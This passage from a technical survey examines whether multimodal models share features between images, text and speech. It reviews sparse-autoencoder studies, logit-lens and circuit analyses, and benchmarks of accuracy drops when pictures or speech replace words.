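| Dog on grass | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sleeping dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
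| Red car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |

P has a modality score of 0.4 / 0.45, or 0.89, and T has a score of 0. For the bridge score, suppose P points along (0.96, 0.28) and T along (0.96, −0.28), where the first number separates dogs from cars and the second separates photos from text. Their similarity is 0.84. The product of P's activation on the photo and T's activation on the caption is 0.64 for each of the two dog pairs and 0 for the others, so it averages 0.32. The bridge score is 0.32 × 0.84, or 0.27. A text feature for grass might often be active together with P, but their bridge score would be 0 if their directions were at right angles.

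In all four models, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they were weakly or rarely active. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted features by their activity, almost all the weight was near 0 or 1.

The evidence for this split is good for common concepts but poor for rare ones. Five autoencoders trained on SigLIP 2 from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.16 between matched features, but the similarity was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which accounted for about 99% of the activity. The most active features also stayed much the same when the ratio of images to text in the training data varied from 5:1 to 1:5. They stand for common things like "red" or "two women", whereas rare ones such as "yaks" changed from run to run.

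### Nearly the same direction, but only one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well each feature's direction separates images from text. Many of the most active features separated the two almost perfectly. A substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, although each activated only on images or only on text.

This happens because the autoencoder scores every feature for each input and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a photo of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the word "dog" has the embedding (0.6, −0.8). The photo scores 0.80 on feature P and 0.35 on feature T, and the word's scores are the reverse. If the autoencoder keeps one feature per input, the photo activates only P and the word activates only T, even though the two features' directions are just 33 degrees apart.

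An image feature and a text feature can still connect the two modalities if photos that activate the first lie fairly close to captions that activate the second in the embedding space. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many of these connections, or bridges, often between groups of features. For example, an image feature for surfboards had high bridge scores with several text features for related descriptions.

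### Baseball in pictures and baseball in words

Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) that a tilt comes from the model rather than the autoencoder. (This is a different team from the one that compared speech with text.) They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so the two modalities did not compete for features. They then looked for image and text features that were active on the same photo–caption pairs.

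In CLIP, the activities of an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. For two features that respond to policemen, the cosine similarity was 0.50. The pattern was similar in three other models, and even pairs with correlations above 0.8 rarely had the same direction.

These similarities are far from 1, but also far from 0, which is roughly the similarity of two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some of the gap from 1 is noise from training, but probably not most of it for common features, since retrained autoencoders on SigLIP 2 had a similarity of 0.92. Some may also come from the data. Baseball photos nearly always show grass and uniforms, which captions rarely mention, so an autoencoder trained only on images could include them in its baseball feature.

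Lee and colleagues also prove that if photos and captions have different embeddings, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. But the proof assumes that a photo and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If the photo shows things the caption leaves out, the embeddings can differ even when every shared concept has the same direction in both modalities.

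### Does the autoencoder create the split?

The limit on active features could lead an autoencoder to learn separate dog features for images and text even if the model has one dog direction for both. The invented photo, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 of a "dog" feature plus 0.8 of an "image" feature, and the word, (0.6, −0.8), is 0.6 of the same "dog" feature plus 0.8 of a "text" feature. An autoencoder that can use two features per input can find these, but one limited to a single feature has to learn the photo and the word as separate dog features. Real autoencoders can use more, often 20 or 32, but merging "dog" with "image" still frees a place for another feature.

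*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. When the shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities, an ordinary autoencoder recovered which inputs used which features with only 0.29 accuracy. Adding a small reward for using similar features to describe matching images and texts raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward, so the reward did not seem to create shared features that weren't in the data.

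They then trained both versions on a million embeddings from each of six CLIP-like models. The reward hardly affected reconstruction. The largest drop was in the smaller CLIP model, where the variance explained fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. In the same model, the features that respond to both modalities had accounted for about a third as much of the match between images and text as the single-modality features did. With the reward, they accounted for about four times as much. (The paper describes a more than tenfold increase across models, but the other five ratios rose by factors of only 1.6 to 3.9.)

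Even without the reward, features for both modalities accounted for most of the match in four of the six models. These autoencoders choose features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. They can therefore choose a general "image" feature first, leaving a remainder in which photos and text look more alike. If this explains the result, the way an autoencoder selects features affects how separate the modalities appear.

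Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. This lowered retrieval scores by at most 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 in five models, but by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features connect images with text, contrary to the view that bridges between single-modality features connect them. Their conclusion applies to the autoencoders' reconstructions, which leave out 12% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings.

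The shared features were also useful for editing. Adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo should lead to photos of sapphires, but the sum also contains features that only text has. Adding only the text's shared features produced vectors much more like those of real photos, and retrieval on a clothing test got no worse.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, blame the split partly on training for reconstruction alone. They add a penalty that makes it cheaper for a photo and its caption to use the same features:

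$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activities of feature $i$ on the photo and the caption. If the photo and caption each use a single feature at strength 1, the penalty is 1.41 when they use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones. The autoencoder also has a separate constant for each modality, so it doesn't need features to represent a fixed offset. During training, the researchers hide the same random set of features from both inputs.

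They tested this by classifying photos using only the feature activities. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 65.7% with an ordinary autoencoder to 84.2% with the penalty, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's full embeddings. Accuracy would be 10% if photos and text had no features in common, so even the ordinary autoencoder found some shared features. For a model that matches music with text, the penalty raised genre-recognition accuracy from 37.6% to 70.5%, almost the 71.0% of the full embeddings. On ImageNet, however, the improved autoencoder reached only 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for CLIP.

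Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any completely split dictionary for matching embeddings can be turned into one with shared features. The proof is of limited help because the new dictionary has one extra feature for every photo–caption pair, and a feature that exists for only one pair is hardly a concept.

Lee and colleagues reply that forcing two directions into one feature loses part of each. If the directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the best single direction loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, which is 21% for the baseball features. They propose keeping two autoencoders and then pairing the features that are active together, without changing any directions. The table compares the methods on CLIP, with the same total number of parameters.

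| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One, with reward for similar features | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One, with penalty for different features | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two, not paired up | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, paired up | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing worked best for captions. The penalty worked slightly better on ImageNet but reconstructed the embeddings less well. The reward worsened performance on both tasks here, so its benefits may depend on the type of autoencoder.

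The two groups' experiments on artificial data seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that a single ordinary autoencoder does well when directions are identical, but Dhimoïla and colleagues found that it fails in that case. A likely reason is that only Dhimoïla and colleagues included features that exist in just one modality. An ordinary autoencoder may find shared concepts easily until it also has to represent features found only in images or only in text.

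I think the finding that almost all activity belongs to single-modality features reflects ordinary autoencoders more than CLIP. Using a different rule for selecting features, or adding a small reward, changes the finding with little loss in reconstruction quality. The differences in direction are better evidence about CLIP, because they also appear when each modality has its own autoencoder. They suggest that images and text partly share concepts, which match well enough to pair up but not well enough to treat as identical.

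### Active for both, but with different meanings

A feature that responds to both images and text may still represent something different in each. Shen, Shi and colleagues (*SAVERA*, 2026) used one sparse encoder for the states of an image model and a language model, but they still had to train the features to respond similarly to both.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, measured how often meanings agree across images and text. They studied hidden states inside Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in images and writes text, rather than a joint embedding space. An ordinary autoencoder treats every image patch separately, and a feature for a park bench may also respond to the grass around it. Their structured autoencoder first groups patches into regions, using the model's attention and the patches' positions. One penalty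 discourages a feature from responding to many regions, and another encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features.

For each feature, AI models then described the image parts and the words that activated it most, and judged whether the two descriptions agreed. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the ordinary autoencoder and the second is for the structured one. The last column is the product of the other two.

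| Layer | Features for both modalities | Of these, consistent meaning | Consistent, of all features described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% / 72.1% | 29.4% / 33.7% | 22.7% / 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% / 48.2% | 32.7% / 36.6% | 25.2% / 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% / 40.4% | 32.2% / 34.8% | 21.9% / 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% / 54.9% | 30.8% / 31.9% | 20.2% / 17.5% |

The structured autoencoder has fewer features that respond to both modalities, but a larger share of them are consistent. As a share of all features, consistent features became rarer at three of the four layers. The structured autoencoder may have broken up features that only seemed to be shared.

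Features that respond to dogs illustrate both cases. One responds to photos of dogs and to words such as "puppy", and another responds to dogs with their tongues out, in both pictures and text. A third responds to pugs in photos but to the word "umpire" in text. The modality score alone might not distinguish such a feature from a shared one.

### The same method on languages

Ordinary autoencoders find features that languages share, even though their training doesn't reward sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues' feature for grammatical gender was influential in 15 languages. There are also language-specific features, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports appear mainly in middle to late layers. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) uses only three features to steer a model from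 English into another language. But these studies examined the inside of language models, not a joint embedding space.

*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. The researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts in many languages, all from a single encoder built for search. These embeddings separate by language much as CLIP's separate by modality. For Chinese queries, the first 20 results contained on average 17.0 irrelevant passages in Chinese and 0.4 in the nine other languages.

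Kim and colleagues then removed the features that were active for at least 99.9% of the texts in a language. The irrelevant results now included 5.3 passages in Chinese and 7.9 in other languages. Across all ten languages, the average ranking score rose from 0.536 to 0.653 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder without removing anything gave 0.541, so nearly all of the gain came from the removal.

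A few features that are almost always on therefore carry much of the language signal, and the remaining features match meaning across languages better once those few are removed. Dhimoïla and colleagues found something similar for images and text, but they needed a reward during training to separate the two kinds of feature so cleanly. This difference suggests that languages share more than images and text do, but it doesn't show how many features they share. English and Chinese could still use different features with similar directions, as images and text do in CLIP, and nobody seems to have calculated an equivalent of the modality score for languages in such a space.

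Whether images and text pass through one network or separate ones may matter as much as the kind of input. In Qwen2.5-VL, image patches and words pass through the same layers. At least 65% of the describable features that an ordinary autoencoder extracted from the model responded to both, although only about a third of these had a consistent meaning.

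## How language models process images in their middle layers

In a language model that accepts images, the hidden states of image patches come to resemble words for what the patches show, and the model can use at least some of this resemblance. But the model processes a picture with largely different components than it uses for an equivalent text, and it usually answers less accurately from the picture. The resemblance may mean either that images and text share a space or that the model translates images into text.

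### From a patch to a word

The logit lens works on image patches as it does on words. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies it to patches inside labelled objects. Patches of a plate give uninformative words in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. A hat and a bowl are readable in the earliest layers, while "red" and "glass" appear later. So images don't all become readable at the same layer. The words from the lens depend only on the picture, because the image comes before the question.

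The lens can also miss content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in layers 26 to 28 of one model, many patches decode to a comma, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component that reflects general properties of text, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Venhoff and colleagues point out that the lens is also unsuited to early layers, which use different coordinates.

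*LatentLens*, which compares image states with the states of words in sentences, reports very different results for the early layers. It tested 15 models, including nine built for the study by training only a projector between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. Another AI model judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted each image patch. Averaged over all layers, it found a fitting word for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. In the nine models built for the study, the rate was mostly between 60% and 85% from the input onwards, even when the encoder was DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

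The criterion was generous, since a word counted even if it was loosely related to the patch or described another part of the image. The words came from about three million image captions, so the nearest match nearly always named something visible. Two large existing models reached only 33–35%. Still, the same judge scored the logit lens much lower, so the logit lens clearly underestimates how much image states resemble text.

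For example, in a picture of written text, the new method found that the patch showing "couch" was nearest to the word "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato". The logit lens predicts the next word, which may differ from what the patch contains.

These results seem to contradict Venhoff and colleagues, who found that image states match text features only from around layer 18 of 26. The results probably differ because Venhoff and colleagues compared image states with text from the same layer. In *LatentLens*, image states at the input were often closest to text states from layers 8 to 16, and they changed little afterwards. An encoder has already combined the image patches before they enter the language model, whereas a word acquires its context layer by layer. The late match may therefore come more from changes in the text states than from changes in the image states. *What Do Visual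 Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that image vectors at the input also partly match the input vectors of words.

### Captions and colours

Wu and colleagues tested whole images using 1,000 captioned photos from MS COCO. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, a photo's hidden state was more similar to its own caption's hidden state than to those of other captions. Unlike CLIP, neither model is trained directly to produce this similarity. However, LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which may explain some of the similarity. Chameleon provides stronger evidence because it converts images into discrete codes instead of using CLIP's encoder.

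They then gave LLaVA images in plain red, green, blue or black, with 2,304 patches in total. In the best middle layers, the nearest word in the model's whole vocabulary was the correct colour for just over 20% of patches, which is far above chance. The prompt also asked about the colour before the image appeared, which may have moved the states towards colour words in general, but that wouldn't explain why red patches gave "red" and not "blue". The patches also aren't independent tests, because those in a plain image are almost identical.

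Real photos gave mixed results. In LLaVA, patches matched the label of the object they showed much better than a random label. In Chameleon, they matched it better in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Chameleon's patches matched the nouns in the photo's caption better than nouns from an unrelated caption.

The strongest of these tests changes the model's answer. Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon an image with two colours, such as red and blue. From a chosen layer to the last, they replaced the states of all the red patches with the output vector for the word "green" minus the one for "red". They then asked which two colours the image contained, and counted the answer as correct only if it named green and blue. With the best starting layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases.

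The second colour is a control. If the new vector made the model output "green" whatever the question, it should disturb the answer about the blue half too. The control is evidence against that explanation, but later layers might still treat the inserted vectors as the word "green" repeated many times and combine it with the blue in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that Chameleon can use word vectors at image positions, but not that it normally represents green patches this way. Wu and colleagues also tried harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer these even without the intervention.

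The test covers only one of the two directions needed to show that the states are interchangeable. Nobody replaced the word "green" in a sentence with the state of a green image patch.

### Text features that respond to pictures

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that no single word expresses. Besides a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues describe features of Claude 3 Sonnet for brain science, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. All of them respond to relevant images, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text.

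For images, though, the evidence consists of examples rather than a success rate. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to interpret. They checked how specific each feature is by having another model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, all from text. The objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* therefore remains untested for images.

Two studies of other models looked at more features. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters compared the images and texts that activated randomly chosen features. They judged features from later layers to have the same meaning in both more often than features from earlier layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the 1% of features in LLaVA that are most active for photos of an ImageNet category with the 1% that are most active for text about it.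 The two sets overlapped for most of the categories examined, though the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

A feature for something visual can come from text. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), which presents preliminary work at Anthropic, describes a feature that responds to eyes in faces drawn with keyboard characters, in code that draws a face and in prose. The passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison makes clear that these are all forms of text. A language model can evidently learn something about the layout of a face without any images.

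### Carrying a task from text to images

A model can also infer a task from text and apply it to a picture. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested this with six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the young of an animal. They gave a model five written examples, like "Greece: Athens", and saved the hidden state at the separator just before the last answer. In a second run, they gave the model only a picture and patched the saved state into the same position. Without the patch, nothing in the input indicated the task, and the model's accuracy was at most 1%.

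The table shows the average accuracy on pictures over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | State from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | State from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

In all three models, a single patched state generally conveyed the task better than the full examples in the prompt, which often led the models to just describe the picture. The effect doesn't depend on a separate image encoder, since it also appeared in Mantis-Fuyu, which takes in raw image patches through one linear layer. In LLaVA, however, the patched state did worse than the prompt on two of the six tasks.

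The state could even come from the text-only model on which a multimodal model was built. Patching from LLaVA's base model gave 37%, and patching from Idefics2's gave 52%, slightly better than using the multimodal models' own states. The multimodal models must therefore be able to apply a task representation formed in a text-only model to pictures.

Here the two modalities share the task, not the content of the picture. The patched state is at a text position in both runs, after the model has processed the examples. Luo and colleagues found that states at this position cluster by task whether the examples are text or images, while the states of the images and words remain separate at the same layer. A model could use the same instruction to "give the capital" for both modalities and still have entirely separate features for Greece in text and in pictures, as long as both eventually lead to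 "Athens".

### Translation into text or a common space

All of these findings fit two accounts of the middle layers. In the first, the model has a common space that represents a dog the same way whether it comes from a photo or a sentence. In the second, the space represents text, and the projector and early layers translate each image into it. A patch showing a dog would be near the word "dog" in either case, so neither the logit lens nor a text-trained autoencoder can distinguish the two accounts. If the language model is frozen, the second account is true almost by construction, because training can only fit images to features learned from text.

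If images and text share a common space, learning from images should change how a model represents text, because both kinds of input would shape the features. If the model only translates, its text states should stay the same. Luo and colleagues' measurements favour translation. For the same written examples, the task states of the base model and the multimodal model had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for states from different tasks. But both models had trained extensively on text before learning from images, and images may affect task states less than they affect the states of words like "zebra".

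Translation alone wouldn't make images different from languages, since Llama 2 also leans towards English words when it reads Chinese. But for languages, there is also evidence from BLOOM of a common space without a dominant language. The equivalent test for images would compare a native model whose training gives text no advantage with a copy trained without images. Chameleon comes closest among the models here, and its results are mixed.

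### Different components for the same task

A model may process similar states in different ways. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that perform a given task. They wrote five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model receives either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of the same objects, and is asked how many bananas there are. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

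For each version, they estimated how much the answer depends on every single neuron and attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). They then kept the smallest set of these components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance, measured by its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Researchers call such a set a circuit. The overlap between a text circuit $T$ and an image circuit $V$ is the number of components in both divided by the number in either, corrected for chance:

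$$\text{overlap} = \frac{J(T,V) - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}, \qquad J(T,V) = \frac{|T\cap V|}{|T\cup V|}$$

$J_{\text{random}}$ is the value for random sets of the same sizes. The average score across three models was 18%. Two sets of 100 components with about 30 in common would have this score if no overlap were expected by chance.

The overlap depends on which part of the prompt the components work on. It was close to zero for the list or picture, 12% for the words of the question, and 38% for the last position, where the model produces its answer. The 12% overlap is surprising because the question was nearly the same in both versions. Gemma 3, one of the three models, was trained on images and text together, so joint training doesn't by itself lead to shared components.

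These percentages probably understate the sharing somewhat. Text circuits contained 7% of all components on average, and image circuits 15%. Because the sizes differ so much, even a text circuit that lay entirely inside the image circuit would have an overlap of only 47% before the correction. Most of the difference in size may come from the picture, which has far more tokens than the list.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether components of the text and image circuits are interchangeable. Performance stayed high when they swapped the components that process the question between the two circuits, and when they swapped those that produce the answer. When they swapped the components that process the list or picture, performance fell to the level obtained with random components. So a model seems to process pictures and lists in different ways but handle the question and answer in similar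 ways, often with different components.

The 18% can't be compared with a figure for two languages, because the researchers didn't run the tasks in two languages. Even Finnish and English might need different components for the early steps, where the model combines pieces of words. The failed exchange is more informative, although the test was crude. A word in a list doesn't correspond to a particular patch of a picture, so the researchers had to apply the exchanged components at every position in the list or picture.

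### Feeding late states back

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image states become similar to text too late to be useful. In their models, the similarity between an image and the matching text rose slowly across layers. By the time it was high, the model had already transferred the relevant information from the image to later parts of the prompt.

To test this, they ran each picture through the model twice. In the first run, they saved the states of all patches at a layer in the second half of the model. In the second run, they inserted those states at a layer in the first half. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for one model on facts about people and landmarks to 17.8 points for another on the mood of a scene.

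Feeding states back also gives the model more processing steps, which might help with any input. When the researchers did the same with the text versions, the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each case, which can make a gain of a few points look larger than it is.

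This result is hard to reconcile with the finding from *LatentLens* that image states resemble text from the start. Part of the conflict comes from how Nikankin and colleagues made their comparison. They compared pictures with text from the same layer, so they would have missed a match with text from a later layer. But if early image states were already as useful as late ones, feeding the late ones back should not have helped. The later layers must add something that helps the model answer the question, even if they change the states only slightly.

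### When the answer draws on the picture

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that a model first processes its text and uses the picture only in its late layers. They studied PaliGemma, which has 18 layers (numbered 0 to 17), using 100 to 200 images. The average attention from the last token to an image patch was low in most layers and peaked at layer 16. This is an average over as many as 1,024 patches, so the total attention to the picture could be large even in layers where the average is low.

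Shanbhag and colleagues also copied states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using a score that is 0 when nothing changes. The score was 0.20 for image states and 34.23 for text states. They conclude that image states hardly change on their way through the model, while text states change continuously.

The contrast comes partly from the test itself. The text positions include the last token, whose final state the model turns into its answer, so putting an early state there is bound to ruin the output. The model never uses the final state of an image patch. The score of 0.20 could therefore also mean that the model has stopped using the image states by layer 15. Copying the early image states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which is consistent with this explanation. Inserting the states of a different photo at layers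 15 to 17 would help to test it. If the output still barely changed, the low score would be weak evidence about whether image states change.

A more direct measurement supports part of the conclusion. The image states had high cosine similarity between adjacent layers, and the lowest was about 0.91, between layers 14 and 15. *LatentLens* also reports small changes in other models.

The evidence that models use the image late in processing is weaker. When Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the 20 attention heads that attend most to the image, the share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 66%, but the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%.

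In another experiment, they replaced some image vectors at the input with the vectors of the most similar words from the caption. Attention to those positions increased, so the model treats a word differently from a patch even when their vectors are close. But the most similar word at the input may not mean the same thing as the patch, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### When pictures replace words

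If images and text led to the same states, it shouldn't matter much whether a question contains the word "aces" or a picture of them. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, tested this by replacing 6,946 words and phrases with pictures in 1,516 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They ran 42 models on both versions. All of them did worse with pictures, by 19.6 percentage points on average. (Hua and colleagues call this difference a modality gap, but it is a drop in accuracy, not the distance between image and text embeddings in CLIP.)

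| Model | Text only | With pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 91.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 76.1% | 16.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7% | 29.4% | 47.4 |

With pictures, InternVL2-8B was barely better than guessing among four options. Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest drop from text to pictures, but partly because it did worse than its rivals on plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more questions correctly with pictures than Gemini-3-Flash did. When Hua and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark using another model to select the questions, Gemini-3-Flash's drop rose to 7.7 points but remained the smallest of the nine models they retested. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

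Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce the drop, but training one model on text in which pictures replaced some of the words did. Its drop was 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same material as plain text.

Hua and colleagues ran two controls to find where the loss occurs. In the first, they kept the original text and added blank white images. Accuracy changed by no more than one point, so longer input is not the problem. In the second, they replaced each phrase with a picture of the written phrase. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.6% with these, only 0.8 points below plain text, and its score fell another 5 points when the pictures showed the things themselves. In seven of nine models, at least 72% of the loss came from this change from pictures of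 phrases to pictures of things. The other two, both weak models, already failed at reading the written phrases.

So capable models have less difficulty receiving pixels than getting from a picture to the intended concept. Some of this difficulty comes from ambiguity in the pictures. Two people who chose among four possible meanings for each of 213 pictures, without seeing the questions, were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. On questions that had both web photos and generated images, accuracy was on average 4.6 points lower with the photos. Generated images tend to show the concept without distracting details. Ambiguity could account for much of the drop of 4 to 8 points in the best models, but it can't account for a drop of 47 points.

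A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model has shared features. A model with one "ace" feature for both modalities would still fail if its encoder represented the ace as another card, and a model with separate features could succeed if both led to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues' experiment links mechanism to behaviour most closely, because changing the image states recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried this on the swapped questions, or replaced the same words with Finnish ones to measure how far accuracy would fall when only the language changed.

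## Speech and other sounds

Language models can link sounds to text whether or not the sounds contain words, so a sound could share features with text even though it is a continuous signal, and even if it has no linguistic form. How closely sounds and text match varies greatly between models, even for the same kind of recording.

Images differ from text because they are continuous and contain no words, and sound helps separate the effects of these two differences. A spoken sentence is as continuous as a photograph and usually passes through an encoder too, but it contains the same words as its transcript. A tone of voice is also continuous, and a word like "angry" captures only part of it. A bark contains no words. If continuity is the main obstacle to sharing features with text, all three should share few, but if the main obstacle is the lack of words, speech should share many and barks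 should share few.

### Fitting a long recording to a short sentence

Many audio models reuse the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which produces 50 vectors per second. A sentence that takes four seconds to say becomes 200 vectors, while its text might be only 12 tokens. Most models therefore shorten the audio sequence before passing it to the language model.

*Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind *LANGSAE EDITING*) describes two common ways to turn speech into vectors. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio produces 25 vectors per second, or 100 for this four-second sentence, while another model produces 64 for a recording of any length. In both cases, a single vector can mix parts of two words, and a hesitation or a drawn-out vowel changes which parts are mixed.

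Kim and colleagues built a model whose projector, during training, produces exactly as many speech vectors as the transcript has tokens. In use, when there is no transcript, a small network estimates the number from the speech. Training also rewards a small angle between each speech state and the text state at the same position, both at the language model's input and at four later layers. At the input, CKA between speech and text was 0.64, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for four earlier models.

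That comparison favours the new model, since its training rewarded similarity directly. Higher similarity didn't guarantee better answers. A variant with a contrastive loss reached a CKA of 0.71 but scored 48.8% on spoken multiple-choice reasoning questions, compared with 52.9% for the standard version.

Models seem to align speech with text to some extent even when nothing in their training specifies which moment of a recording belongs to which word. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, trained eight models that join Whisper's encoder to a language model through a small projector. They gave each model the same questions as speech and as text, then found the speech state most similar to each text token's state. From one token to the next, the best match usually moved forward through the recording. The rank correlation between the order of the tokens and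 the order of their matches averaged 0.85.

Part of this order may come from position alone, because hidden states also encode how far along the input they are. Comparing each recording with the transcript of a different sentence would show how large that part is.

### Closer in direction, further apart in distance

Xiang and colleagues also averaged the states over each whole question and compared the averages layer by layer. In deeper layers, the speech and text averages pointed in more similar directions but were farther apart. They interpret this as the directions aligning while the magnitudes diverge, which may preserve what is specific to each modality.

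The two trends can go together for a simpler reason. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to them. Take these invented speech and text states:

| Layer | Speech | Text | Cosine similarity | Distance | Distance divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Late | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

Speech and text states have the same magnitude as each other in each layer, so the growing distance between them doesn't show that they differ more in magnitude. Relative to that magnitude, they move closer together.

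Xiang and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the states. On a set of spoken factual questions, they turned each of the three speech vectors that matched the text worst to point in the same direction as its text counterpart. This raised accuracy in three of the four models tested. Giving the vectors the same length as their counterparts lowered accuracy in three of the four. In the most accurate model, based on Llama 3.1, turning the vectors raised the score from 45.8% to 49.2%, almost halfway to the 53.2% it reached with written questions.

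But the text vectors came from a correct transcript, so the change may have just supplied the correct word. In one example, the model had mistaken "Brittany" for "Britain". The experiment shows that the model can use text directions at speech positions, but not that a wrong direction is usually what limits its performance.

Across five sets of test questions, the eight models scored on average 16.5 points lower with speech than with text. Training on speech had also cost them 8.8 points on written questions, compared with the original language models. (Speech researchers often call the first difference, the accuracy gap, a modality gap.)

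In models whose training changed only a small set of added weights, the average cosine similarity between speech and text explained 75% of the variation in the accuracy gap. In fully retrained models, it explained 39%. But each data point is a stage in a model's training, and similarity and spoken accuracy both tend to improve as training continues, so the correlation may partly reflect that shared trend.

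### Similar middle layers, different answers

A model can represent speech and text similarly in its middle layers and still answer much less accurately when given speech. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested four models on general-knowledge questions from SpeechMMLU and reasoning questions from BBH. The answers to these questions depend only on the words. The table shows how many points lower each model scored with speech than with text, and how well speech and text matched in its middle layers.

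| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Match in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 58.8 | about 12.1 | Broad, less tied to particular layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Weak |

Hsu and colleagues assigned each segment of speech to a text token, using a method that can stretch or squeeze time but not reverse it. They averaged the speech states for each token and then measured the similarity between layers with CKA. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA was low in the first layers and high in the middle ones. In a check without averaging, CKA rose 0.09 to 0.13 more in the middle layers than it did with the text positions shuffled, so some of the similarity depends on matching the right words.

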